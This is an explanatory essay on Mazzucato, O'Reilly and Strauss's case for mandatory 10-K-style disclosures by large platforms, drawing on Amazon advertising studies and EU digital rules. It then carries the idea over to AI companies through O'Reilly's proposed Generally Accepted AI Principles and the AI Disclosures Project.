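# Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss on mandatory disclosure for Big Tech and AI companies

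## What Big Tech's public reports leave out

Publicly traded companies in the United States must regularly report on their business, mainly through the 10-K, an annual report filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. Investors read 10-Ks to judge what a share is worth. Competitors, journalists and regulators read them too, because they are the only regular source of audited figures for many large companies. Mariana Mazzucato, Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and Josh Ryan-Collins argue that the largest technology companies' 10-Ks contain very little information about their market power.

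Mazzucato is an economist and the founding director of the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose at University College London, where Ryan-Collins and Strauss also did research. O'Reilly, a publisher, founded O'Reilly Media and popularized the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0". Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins, Strauss and O'Reilly published a policy report, *Crouching tiger, hidden dragons*, in December 2021. *Regulating Big Tech* (Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues, 2023), an academic paper in the spring 2023 issue of the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, proposed mandatory reports on free products, user numbers and monetization, the process of turning users' attention or data into revenue. The Social Science Research Council, the New York body where O'Reilly and Strauss later continued the work, dates that paper to 2024 on its project page but cites the same issue. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato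 published a shorter policy brief in June 2023. "Big Tech" in these texts means Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

### How companies divide up their results

Segment reporting rules determine which parts of a business must have their finances shown separately. They exist because a 10-K with only company-wide totals would be of little use to someone studying a company with a dozen businesses. From 1976, US accounting standards required companies to split their results by industry and region, using criteria set outside the company. Companies lumped too much together, so in 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes the standards, adopted a "management approach", under which companies publicly report the same segments their managers use internally.

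The accounting firm KPMG describes the procedure in four steps. A company identifies its "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive. It lists its operating segments, and may combine similar ones. It then determines which segments it must report and publishes the required figures for them. The CFA Institute's *Segment Disclosures Survey Report* defines an operating segment as a component that earns revenue and incurs expenses, has its own financial information, and has results that the chief decision maker reviews. The company considers size only after it has listed its segments. A segment is reportable if it makes up at least 10 percent of the segments' combined revenue, assets, or profit or loss.

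Most of the authors' objections follow from this order of steps. Managers draw up the list, and the 10 percent test applies only to what is on it. A product can bring in a fifth of a company's revenue without being reported separately if the chief executive reviews its results only as part of something larger. Apple defines its segments by geography, so it does not have to report a profit figure for the App Store, as Mazzucato and Strauss pointed out in *Big Tech must stop hiding*, a January 2022 column in the Gulf Times. (Apple does publish revenue for broad product groups, but it includes the App Store in a group called Services.) A percentage threshold also rises as a company grows. At a company with $250 billion in yearly revenue, a product line with $20 billion in sales falls short of the revenue test, although it would be a large corporation on its own.

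O'Reilly made a harsher complaint in an opinion piece for The Information, a technology news outlet. He wrote that companies must report separately any product line that reaches 10 percent, and that this requirement is "weakly enforced and typically ignored". In the column, Mazzucato and Strauss instead blame the discretion that the rules allow. Their explanation fits the rules better, because the test covers operating segments, not product lines. A company that reports a giant product as part of a bigger segment may well be complying, and stricter enforcement would then change little.

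Investors had asked for more detail, and FASB has since amended the standard. Its *ASU 2023-07* (2023) requires companies to disclose the significant expenses of each reportable segment, starting with the 10-Ks for 2024 (Deloitte, *On the Radar*). The amendment did not change how companies identify their segments, according to Grant Thornton's *FASB expands segment disclosure requirements*. Meta therefore has to give more detail on the costs of its "Family of Apps" segment, which includes Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but still gives no separate profit for any of the four. Deloitte explains that the choice of segments is also the basis for what a company must write in the sections on its business and management's discussion of results.

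### From free products to late regulation

Platforms often depend on free or subsidized products to draw users in, Mazzucato and Strauss write in the Gulf Times column, and a large user base in one product lets a company extend its dominance to another. Their example is Microsoft, which could bundle the workplace chat program Teams with Word. Once users settle into a family of products, rivals that offer only one of them struggle to attract those users. This kind of power may not lead to a high price, or to a high profit on the product in question, which may earn nothing directly.

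A 10-K, however, mainly reports financial figures. A free product with no revenue of its own hardly fits the definition of an operating segment, and segment reporting does not require a company to report how many people use it. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss's clearest example is Alphabet. At the time of their column, it owned at least nine products with more than a billion monthly users each, including YouTube, Android, Chrome, Gmail and Google Maps. Its 10-K grouped most of the resulting income under "advertising" and added a few figures for YouTube and Google Cloud. It did not show how many people used Chrome or what Maps contributed to ad sales.

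Such counts are operating metrics, the non-financial measures a company uses to run its service. Mazzucato and Strauss note that companies sometimes quote monthly user numbers on calls with investors but do not systematically report them in the 10-K, where the legal standard is higher. Meta is a partial exception. Its 10-K has long included a count of people who use at least one of its apps on a given day, but not separate counts for Instagram or WhatsApp.

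As a result, the authors argue, regulators begin each case with almost no information and finish it too late. The column describes US practice as a "war of attrition" against past conduct, with appeals that outlast the market conditions at issue. According to the June 2023 brief from the UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, the issues that regulators take up depend on "slivers of information" from whistleblowers, long court cases and interest groups.

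This last step is the weakest, or at least the hardest to check. A competition authority can demand internal documents once it has opened an investigation, so it mainly lacks information before then, both reasons to investigate and past figures for comparison. Publishing figures does not guarantee quick action either. Google's share of web searches was widely known for well over a decade before the US Justice Department sued the company over search in 2020. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss have a better case where outsiders could not estimate the missing figure.

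Amazon Web Services, for example, began renting out computing power in 2006, but Amazon first reported it as a separate segment in April 2015. Mazzucato and Strauss conclude that its full scale "appears to have been kept hidden from competitors" for longer than regulators should have allowed. According to Amazon's later filings, the cloud business had sales of about $4.6 billion in 2014, only some 5 percent of Amazon's total, but its operating profit was larger than that of the whole company, because the other businesses together lost money. Had Amazon listed it as an operating segment, it would have failed the 10 percent test on revenue but easily passed it on profit. The lack of disclosure harmed competition because high profits normally attract rivals, and rivals could not see these. It is uncertain how much this delayed anyone, since Google and Microsoft were both selling cloud services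 well before 2015.

Apple's App Store shows the same problem. Epic Games, the maker of the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple over the store's rules and fees, and the store's profitability was disputed at the 2021 trial. Apple maintained that it did not keep a separate profit and loss account for the App Store. That position is convenient under the management approach, because a company does not have to publicly report a profit that its chief executive does not review. The public got a figure only because Epic could afford to sue. An accounting expert for Epic estimated the store's operating margin at more than 75 percent, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found the estimate credible.

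### Algorithmic attention rent

In later work, the authors tried to explain how platforms use the power that doesn't appear in their reports. In economics, a rent is the profit above the competitive level that the owner of something scarce can collect. On a platform, the scarce thing is users' attention. The authors use the term "algorithmic attention rent" for the gain a dominant platform makes by steering that attention away from the best results it could show.

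An online shop with millions of products has to rank them, because nobody can inspect them all. If the ranking is good, users learn over time to trust the top results and stop checking further down. The platform can then sell the top places. Users keep clicking there out of habit, and sellers who once earned a high place through quality or price now have to pay for it. O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, adds that sellers pass some of this cost on to customers.

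A standard argument in US competition law is that a platform that worsens its results will lose its users, because searching online takes almost no effort. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024), in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, quote this doctrine as "competition is just a click away." They answer that people who rely on an algorithm to sort through an enormous supply are badly placed to notice what it has left out. The disagreement therefore depends on an empirical question, whether people discount a bad result when it appears at the top.

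O'Reilly agrees with the economist Joseph Schumpeter that a temporary rent can be a fair reward for innovation, and he thinks the early success of the big platforms was an example. Rents become harmful, in his view, when a platform keeps raising sellers' fees without giving them anything of comparable value in return. He cites Amazon's figures for the last quarter of 2023 as a warning sign. Online sales grew by 9 percent from a year earlier, while fees from outside sellers grew by 20 percent and advertising by 27 percent. These figures fit the theory, but they would look much the same if sellers were buying more of a service they found useful.

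Attention rent also differs from "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* for companies claiming human experience as free raw material and turning it into behavioral data. Zuboff objects to the taking of the data itself. In *Kirill Chernovol on M. Mazzucato's book "Rent in the Digital Age"*, a review of a 2026 book edition of the work on rents, Chernovol writes that the book approaches its subject through the management of attention and "not through the collection of personal data per se". A platform could use detailed knowledge of a user to find exactly what that user wants, and no attention rent would arise, while a platform that knew nothing about the user could still fill the page with ads. The two complaints overlap in practice, and O'Reilly also faults Facebook for harvesting data to sell more advertising.

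### The Amazon study

Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss use Amazon as their main test case because it sells places in its own search results. Some listings are organic results, which Amazon's algorithm ranks by relevance, without payment for position. Others are ads that look much the same apart from a small "Sponsored" label. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $47 billion in 2023, up from less than $3 billion in 2016.

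Rufus Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato published their study, *Behind the Clicks*, in the journal *Information Economics and Policy* in December 2024. They examined the three most-clicked products in each of more than 2,000 product searches on Amazon and estimated how well a product's price, relevance and position on the screen predicted clicks. Position was a strong predictor after they adjusted for how prominent each position is. Users responded less to price and relevance among the five most prominent results, typically four of them ads, than elsewhere on the page. The most-clicked ads were on average 17 percent more expensive than the most-clicked organic results and about a third less relevant. By "less relevant", O'Reilly explains, they mean that the advertised products stood 33 percent lower in Amazon's own ranking.

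The product at the top is normally also the one the algorithm rates best, so it is hard to tell whether people click on it because of its position or because of the product itself. Ads help a study like this one because they can put a lower-ranked product in a high position. But the averages cover only products that had already drawn the most clicks, and an advertised product in that group may have an advantage, such as a known brand, that neither price nor rank captures.

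In a statement printed with O'Reilly's article, an Amazon spokesperson said that the research "misrepresents and overstates the limited data it uses". The company said that it always labels ads clearly, that its results reflect relevance, popularity, price and delivery speed, and that advertising is "entirely optional" for sellers. It also said that growing sales by independent sellers add to its revenue from services, and that many of its ads do not appear in the store. These last two points are fair objections to the comparison of growth rates, but they do not address the evidence on clicks, and Amazon offered no alternative figures for the price or rank of advertised products.

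Two independent studies reached similar figures on price. Yu, an economist then at Stanford, collected results for several thousand popular search terms six times a day over two months in 2022, for a total of more than a million searches. He found that products in the top ads cost 16 percent more than comparable organic results. For *Sponsored is the New Organic*, Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's US, Indian, German and French sites. About 85 percent of the searches returned at least one ad above the first organic result, and usually two or three. To measure relevance, the researchers paged through the results as far as Amazon allowed and noted where each advertised product first appeared as an organic result. In US searches within a single product category, 65 percent of the top ads were for products that did not appear organically on the first three pages.

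The top ads were also more expensive than the same number of top organic results in 71 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the country. Dash and colleagues report that ads cost at least 50 percent more in more than half of cases. But in their US figures, ads were more expensive in only 71 percent of cases and at least 20 percent more expensive in 81 percent, which can't both be true of the same set of searches. The 20 and 50 percent figures therefore probably cover only searches in which the ads cost more. Customers rated the ads lower than the organic results in 60 percent of cases in France but only 44 percent in the US.

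Danelski (2023), in *Online consumers shy away from sponsored product listings*, reports on a study led from the University of California, Riverside, which found that people are suspicious of sponsored listings and often prefer organic ones near the top. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users click wherever the platform directs them. One possible explanation is that many do not notice the label. Dash and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which almost half of Amazon's customers could not tell ads from organic results.

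### Does the organic ranking show what is best for users?

The 33 percent figure measures a loss to users only if the organic ranking is a good guide to what they want. In the lecture slides *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss (2024) treats the organic algorithm as the constant against which sellers compete, but does not settle whether it is a better benchmark than price or profit.

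Organic rank may not be a reliable measure of relevance, because Amazon's algorithm learns from past clicks and purchases, and ads influence both. According to Dash and colleagues, the complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Amazon in 2023 cites internal experiments in which advertised products were 46 times more likely to get a click. A product's organic rank may therefore partly reflect its seller's past advertising. This would make advertised products look more relevant than they are, so the true gap in relevance between advertised and organic results could be wider than the measured one.

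Amazon's treatment of its own products also raises doubt about whether its search ranking is neutral. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021) found that Amazon's brands and exclusive products made up 5.8 percent of the sample but took the top place 19.5 percent of the time. Competing brands took it about as often, though they had more than 13 times as many products. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021) adds that Amazon placed these products ahead of rivals with better ratings and, judging by the number of reviews, higher sales. Most of the listings were labeled "sponsored result" in the page's code but not on the screen, so it is unclear whether they count as organic results. Waldfogel (2024) later found that Amazon's house brands had shifted in rank relative to other products in Europe, the US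 and elsewhere, while other common brands had not. Evidently, Amazon can adjust the ranking for its own goods, which means the ranking is not a neutral measure of relevance.

Yu tested the benchmark more directly, by estimating from purchases how much buyers valued each product and comparing that with its organic rank. The two were moderately related in most markets. Ads were still worse than organic results in similar positions, which supports the authors. But in markets with many new or very different products, the organic ranking was often less accurate, and ads could help buyers find good products. Greminger (2022) found that rankings built to maximize the platform's revenue can also raise consumer welfare, and that they are only slightly worse for consumers than the best possible ranking.

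Yu then simulated Amazon without ads. If the commission that sellers pay on each sale stayed the same, consumer surplus (the value consumers get beyond the price they pay) would rise by 12.6 percent and sellers' profits by 14.1 percent. But Amazon would have reason to raise the commission. In the model it rises by 4.7 percentage points, which leaves consumers 4.3 percent worse off than they are with ads and sellers 8.4 percent worse off. Yu concludes that a cap on the number of ads would serve both groups better than a ban. This complicates Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss's account but does not refute it. If Amazon can recover lost advertising income through commissions, its power over sellers does not depend on ads, and ads are only one possible source of rent.

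Yu assumes that buyers can judge accurately what a product is worth to them. Rock and colleagues dispute this for the top of the page, where they found people less sensitive to price and relevance. If they are right, some purchases that the model counts as satisfied preferences are caused by a product's position, and the harm from ads is larger than Yu's figures suggest. Outsiders can only collect search pages and infer the rest, while Amazon could find out much more easily because it records what its customers see, click, buy and return.

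## What platforms would have to report

In a 2023 paper, Mazzucato and colleagues propose mandatory 10-K-style disclosures for digital platforms. Companies would publish operating metrics they already use internally, such as monthly active users. They would report on their free products and explain how they make money from users' data and attention. They would also break down their finances by product, which would require new segment reporting rules. The requirements would apply first to gatekeepers, platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach users, and eventually to every digital platform.

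The June 2023 brief from the UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose sorts the same material by the sides of a platform: the side that brings in revenue, the free or subsidized side, and the monetization that connects them. On Google Search, advertisers pay and searchers don't. Figures from the paying side alone are hard to interpret, because a search engine's ad revenue is the product of four numbers:

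revenue = searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

For years, Alphabet's 10-K has given the percentage change in paid clicks and in the price per click. It does not give the number of searches or the number of ads per search, so a reader who sees paid clicks rise can't tell whether people searched more or Google showed them more ads.

### Which products would count

The December 2021 report and the January 2022 Gulf Times column proposed requiring companies to publish detailed finances for any product with more than $5 billion in yearly revenue. Mazzucato and Strauss noted that this would cover Apple's AirPods and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The current test for segments is 10 percent of revenue, which is $25 billion at a company with $250 billion in revenue, or five times the proposed threshold. Microsoft first published Azure's yearly revenue in July 2025, when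 it had passed $75 billion, fifteen times the threshold.

A fixed dollar amount has support from outside the group. Georgiev (2019), in the UCLA Law Review, examined materiality, the US legal test of whether a reasonable investor would probably consider information important. Companies judge importance relative to their own size, so the largest, which Georgiev calls "too big to disclose", can lawfully leave out matters that are very large in absolute terms.

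Revenue thresholds do not capture free products, so the column also called for operating data on any product above "a certain threshold" of monthly users, but did not give a number. In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, circulated in 2023 and published in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2024, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato proposed a threshold of 100 million monthly users, which would cover Chrome, Gmail, Google Maps and WhatsApp.

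Neither threshold defines what counts as a product. A company that can draw its segments to suit itself could try to do the same with products, for example by treating Maps as a feature of Search. Revenue and user numbers by product would probably be fairly reliable, but profit would be much less so, because Search, Maps and YouTube share data centers and engineers, and any division of those costs is partly arbitrary.

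### The list of metrics

*Algorithmic Attention Rents* also lists what platforms should report. It starts with ad load, the amount of advertising shown per page, search or session, broken down by decile. A platform would sort its pages from fewest ads to most, divide them into ten equal groups and publish the average for each group.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with no ads | 70 | 80 |
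| Pages with two ads | 20 | 10 |
| Pages with six ads | 10 | 0 |
| Pages with eight ads | 0 | 10 |
| Total ads | 100 | 100 |
| Average ads per page | 1 | 1 |
| Average in the busiest tenth | 6 | 8 |

In year two, the tenth of pages with the most ads went from six ads per page to eight, and its share of all ads rose from 60 percent to 80. The company could still truthfully announce that its average ad load had not changed and that fewer pages carried any ads. On a real search engine, those ad-heavy pages would mostly be results for the searches that advertisers pay most for, such as insurance or hotels, where a poor choice can also cost the user most. A regulator could use the decile figures to decide which searches to examine, but the figures would not prove harm, since eight good ads may serve someone shopping for a hotel well.

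Platforms would also report how many clicks go to organic results and how many to ads. Together with ad load, this would show whether ads are gaining clicks because there are more of them or because each one draws more. Neither figure would include the price or quality of what people clicked on, which researchers had to measure themselves in the Amazon study.

The most useful figure for search engines to report may be how much traffic they send to outside sites compared with their own services. A hotel booking site can tell when its visits from Google fall, but not whether all its rivals lost visits too or whether Google's own hotel pages gained them.

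Marketplaces would report gross merchandise volume, which is the total value of goods sold through the site, and the fees that sellers pay. Fees divided by volume give the platform's cut. Suppose sellers sell goods worth $100 billion and pay $30 billion in commissions, delivery charges and advertising. If sales grow to $110 billion and fees to $36 billion, the cut rises from 30 to almost 33 percent. O'Reilly's comparison of growth rates at Amazon could not show whether its cut had risen, because it lacked the value of outside sellers' sales. The cut can also rise because sellers are buying more delivery, so platforms would have to report each type of fee separately. eBay and Etsy already publish their sales volume every quarter.

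The last item is a written account of monetization that explains which products gather users' attention, where the platform sells that attention and how it charges for it. This could reveal what Maps or Chrome contributes to Alphabet's ad business. But companies could fill this item with vague language more easily than any other, as they often do in the descriptive parts of a 10-K.

The list has no separate item for changes to ranking algorithms. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss point out that platforms already track the effects of such changes, but outsiders would have to infer a change from its effects on clicks and traffic. That could be difficult, because a drop in traffic to outside sites might follow from a new ranking formula, a new page layout or a shift in what people search for.

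### Why disclosure comes before limits

If a regulator had capped the average number of ads instead of requiring these reports, the cap would have missed the change in the example, because the average stayed at one. A cap of six ads per page would have caught it, but might also have removed some of the useful ads that Yu found on Amazon or led the platform to raise its commissions.

The main reason Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss give for disclosure is that regulators cannot yet tell a platform that earns its profits by being useful from one that extracts them. In the Gulf Times column, Mazzucato and Strauss argue that authorities need to compare prices, costs and investment, and that company-wide totals mix "value-creating" activities with "value-extractive" ones. Another argument for disclosure is that a useless statistic only wastes some accountants' time, whereas a badly set limit can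 make a service worse for everyone who uses it. The three do not reject limits in principle, and Strauss and colleagues later looked at how antitrust and consumer protection law could restrain Amazon's advertising.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Mazzucato and Strauss answer the objection about cost by arguing that publishing these numbers would be no burden, because platforms already use them to judge their products. This somewhat understates the cost. Internal figures can be rough, but investors can sue over a false figure in a 10-K, so each one needs a fixed definition, controls and legal review. Still, the thresholds limit the expense to companies that can easily afford it.

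Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. Ad load is visible to anyone who collects enough pages, and totals for clicks or traffic would not let a rival copy a ranking formula. But competitors could use finances by product to see which businesses are worth entering, so Amazon would have had good reason to object to publishing its cloud profits before 2015. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss want disclosure to attract competitors, so they can't answer that it would leave a platform's profits untouched. They have to argue that the public gains more from the competition than the company loses.

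Companies would also try to make their reported numbers look better. "Ads per page" means little on a page that scrolls forever, and a platform could lower its ad load without improving its results by promoting its own goods in place of labeled ads. The 2023 paper chooses metrics that platforms use internally, which offers some protection because a company that distorts them also misleads its own managers. But FASB relied on much the same reasoning when it adopted the management approach to segments, and Apple could then say that it kept no separate accounts for the App Store. A fixed list such as the one in *Algorithmic Attention Rents* is safer, especially if one item can reveal manipulation of another. For example, a platform that replaced ads with its own goods would report a lower ad load but more traffic to its own products.

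### Would anyone act on the figures?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from mergers. In *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, Barrios and Wollmann (2024) studied how US public companies behave when telling investors about a deal also alerts the antitrust authorities. Companies must notify the authorities before large mergers, but most mergers are too small to require notice. Securities law also requires a public company to announce a merger promptly if it is worth at least 10 percent of the buyer's assets.

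In an earlier version of the paper, Barrios and Wollmann (2022) compared deals just above and just below the 10 percent line, leaving out larger deals that the authorities would hear about anyway. Just above the line, the share of deals with a public announcement was 34 percent higher, and the share between companies in the same industry, which are the most likely to reduce competition, was 11 percent lower. When they repeated the comparison for the larger deals, announcements were again more common above the line, but same-industry deals were not rarer. Managers therefore seem to be avoiding the attention of antitrust officials rather than the trouble of filing a report.

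This is good support for the authors' premise that information meant for investors can help competition authorities. It also shows how much companies leave undisclosed when they can. Accounting rules require companies to report their total yearly spending on cash mergers. Barrios and Wollmann compared those totals with the deals companies had disclosed individually, and estimated that undisclosed mergers came to $1.85 trillion between 2002 and 2016. The 10 percent threshold also has the weakness Georgiev describes. Google's largest acquisition, the $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, was worth less than a tenth of Alphabet's assets.

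The comparison with platform metrics is limited, though. A merger is a single event, and US law already lets the authorities block one that harms competition. No US law sets a limit on how many ads are too many, so a platform that reported a rising ad load would have less to fear. Publicity can sometimes change companies' behavior without a penalty. Barrios and Wollmann cite research in which restaurants improved after their hygiene scores were published, and in which mining companies changed their safety practices once they had to report accidents in their annual reports. But sellers who depend on Amazon mostly can't go elsewhere as diners can, and Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss's own theory holds that users rarely notice what a ranking has left out. Their proposal therefore relies on regulators more than these examples do.

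### Direct rules as the alternative

Fletcher (2023), in *International pro-competition regulation of digital platforms*, argues for regulating platforms' conduct directly because competition law alone is not enough. The paper appeared in the same issue of the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* as Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss's. Platforms grow dominant partly through economies of scale and because each new user makes the service more valuable to others, neither of which is an offense. Fines may not deter companies this rich, and remedies tend to be narrow. When the Dutch authority found that Apple had wrongly tied dating apps to its payment system, Apple changed its practice only for dating apps and only in the Netherlands.

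Fletcher's account of the delays complicates the case for disclosure. A price comparison site, Foundem, complained in 2009 that Google favored its own shopping service. The European Commission ruled against Google in 2017, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2021. Regulators knew of the suspected conduct from the start. The delay came from building a case that would survive an appeal, and better annual reports would have shortened it only partly.

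Fletcher prefers rules set in advance for a few named companies, as in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it runs certain kinds of platform, has a market value of at least €75 billion or EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can contest the presumption. Fletcher acknowledges that rules can fit a particular platform badly and that a problem solved in one place may reappear in another.

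On July 23, 2026, the European Commission gave Google its first penalty under the DMA. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), it found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own services, including shopping, flights and hotels, more favorably than it should. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the €890 million total also covered restrictions on app developers in the Play Store. The search violation accounted for €460 million, or 0.13 percent of Alphabet's turnover, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission dated the breach to March 2024, so its decision took 28 months, compared with about eight years in the earlier shopping case. But the finding does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places among its results. Figures on outgoing traffic would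 show whether those summaries were keeping users on Google, whatever Google called the feature.

Direct rules and disclosure work better together than either does alone. Rules can give a regulator a quick way to act on the figures platforms disclose, and without those figures it would struggle to check whether a platform has obeyed the rules or found a way around them.

### What the law now requires

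US law has moved very little toward the proposal. The 2023 amendment to the segment rules did not change the size tests or the ways companies may combine segments (EY, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Business Line Reporting Revamp Leaves Investors Wanting More* (2023) reported that, while FASB was still consulting, investors complained it was tinkering with the rules instead of overhauling them. KPMG says SEC staff have worried for several years that companies disclose too few segments, and describes this as a concern about compliance. That gives some support to O'Reilly's charge of weak enforcement.

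The EU has gone further, mostly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on how online services handle content and advertising. The DSA requires all but small online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. Those with at least 45 million users must also keep a public archive of ads that shows the advertiser's name and how many people each ad reached. Nobody can calculate ad load from the archive, because it does not show how many pages the platform served or how many ads each page carried.

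| What the authors want published | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of each large product | No general duty | Required by the DSA for platforms and search engines, EU users only |
| Ad load by decile; organic and paid clicks | No | No |
| Traffic to outside sites and to own services | No | No, but the DMA bans gatekeepers from favoring their own services in rankings |
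| Sales volume and seller fees | No general duty to report volume; some fees appear as revenue | No; the DMA gives advertisers price data on their own ads |
| Account of monetization | General description of the business | Partial: main factors in recommendations (DSA), summary of how gatekeepers profile users (DMA) |
| Finances of products above $5 billion | Only if the product is a reportable segment | No |

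User numbers are the only proposed disclosure that either the EU or the United States comes close to requiring. The EU's rule leaves out Chrome and Gmail because they are not online platforms under the Digital Services Act. In the United States, companies can stop publishing user numbers, as Meta did in 2024 with its separate figures for Facebook.

Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss want their metrics reported every quarter, but the SEC has proposed letting public companies choose to report results twice a year. In July, Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that investor and adviser groups, including the CFA Institute, had warned that this would widen information gaps. An analysis in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published in late November, concluded that the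 proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates its harms.

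## Carrying the idea over to AI systems

O'Reilly (2023), in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, applied the argument to AI a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had just called for a pause in advanced AI research. Dozens of organizations had also published AI principles, such as "avoid unfair bias". O'Reilly complained that these principles gave little detailed guidance on questions such as when a company may collect faces from surveillance cameras, or what it must do if its system is less accurate for some skin colors. Companies released facts irregularly, in research papers or on calls with investors, and whistleblowers supplied others, so comparing one year with the next was almost impossible.

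### The accounting analogy

Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to track their own ventures, and other businesses adopted it because it was useful. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes how the practice became law in the United States. After the 1929 stock market crash, the American Institute of Accountants identified the best existing practices and proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles". The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold stock to the public to register and report regularly, but left the details to accountants. FASB has written the standards since 1973. Auditors check the reports, and investors, banks and tax authorities rely on them.

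O'Reilly thinks AI could take the same path, because developers already measure and control their models for their own purposes. They collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train it to give highly rated ones. They also attack their own models to find weaknesses, filter their output and record how customers use the models. Regulators would start by requiring detailed reports on these methods. The companies would agree on a common set of metrics, and regulators would make the best practices compulsory as they emerged. An independent body like FASB would oversee the standards, an agency like the SEC would enforce them and auditors would check the reports. O'Reilly suggested the name "Generally Accepted AI Principles".

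The reports would go to regulators and the public, and companies much smaller than those that file 10-Ks would probably have to publish them. O'Reilly also supported a public ledger of incidents, an idea from the AI safety researcher Heather Frase, and testing by outside laboratories like those that certify electrical devices. He made an exception for dangers that nobody can undo, such as the spread of poorly understood models that run on a laptop. In those cases, rules may have to come before industry practice.

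The first step of the analogy is the weakest. A merchant who keeps bad books misjudges the business, so owners and investors both want an accurate profit figure. An AI company has a similar reason to measure whether customers stay, but much less reason to measure harm to people who aren't its customers. Accounts also have a common unit, money, which most AI metrics lack. If the share of requests that a model refuses falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, the model may have become more permissive or stopped refusing harmless requests, or users may be making fewer dangerous requests. A standards body could fix a set of test requests, but companies could then train their models to pass that test.

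O'Reilly and Strauss ran into this problem themselves. They wrote in 2025 that they "didn't get very far initially" because it was hard to find a standard language for such a new technology.

### The risk that can be predicted

In April 2024 O'Reilly, Strauss, Mazzucato and Rock gave a different reason to start with disclosure. They accept David Collingridge's thesis that nobody can reliably predict the risks of a new technology, but argue that one kind of AI risk is generally knowable in advance, the harm that arises when a company profits from using its model in ways that conflict with society's interests. Search engines and online shops first used algorithms to help their users and later, as growth slowed, to raise their own profits. We can expect AI companies to face the same pressure to raise profits without forecasting what their models will be able to do, so the four want to see how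 those companies make money before the pressure builds.

This is a good argument for looking at business models early, but it helps predict the general direction of a company's behavior more than any particular harm. A company funded by subscriptions might want long conversations because they keep customers loyal, or short ones because each answer costs it money.

In the same article, the four suggest that Facebook might have done less to exploit its users' privacy for advertising revenue if regulators had made it publish its ad load and similar figures. Ad load is a poor measure of that exploitation, because Facebook could have earned more by using more personal data to target ads without changing its ad load. An account of how it turned data into revenue would have been more useful. O'Reilly and his coauthors add that Facebook's practices lasted longer because users could not easily take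 their data elsewhere and outsiders could not audit its algorithms, so they did not expect disclosure alone to be enough.

In February 2024, Mazzucato and Strauss had asked for disclosure closer to the cause. In a column that The Jordan Times reprinted as *The algorithm and its discontents* (2024), they want platforms to state in their 10-Ks what their algorithms optimize for and how they make money from users. This proposal falls under one of five principles; the others are letting users move their data and connect rival services, giving users more control over what they see, judging design changes by their long-term effects, and using publicly run AI to check the quality of ads and other output.

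Their example of long-term effects comes from Meta. A team there found in 2020 that sending fewer intrusive notifications improved both app use and satisfaction over a year, although the short-term effects were very different. A company that reports only that it "optimizes for engagement" therefore leaves out an important detail about the period over which it measures engagement.

### The AI Disclosures Project

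In July 2024 the Social Science Research Council announced the AI Disclosures Project, led by O'Reilly and Strauss. The Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation fund it. According to its page on the council's website, the project aims to create a disclosure and auditing framework that could become the basis for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". The added word "management" reflects the project's focus on how companies run and sell their products. O'Reilly later compared focusing only on model safety to inspecting cars at the factory and ignoring how people drive them.

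In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that imbalance. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They then used a keyword search and an OpenAI language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The researchers split credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risky uses and behavior, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with its users too much.

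Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers covered any of these areas. The researchers found just 6 company papers and 16 university papers on persuasion, sycophancy and similar behavior, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Most company safety research dealt with training and testing models before release. Across generative AI, the companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50 percent more citations.

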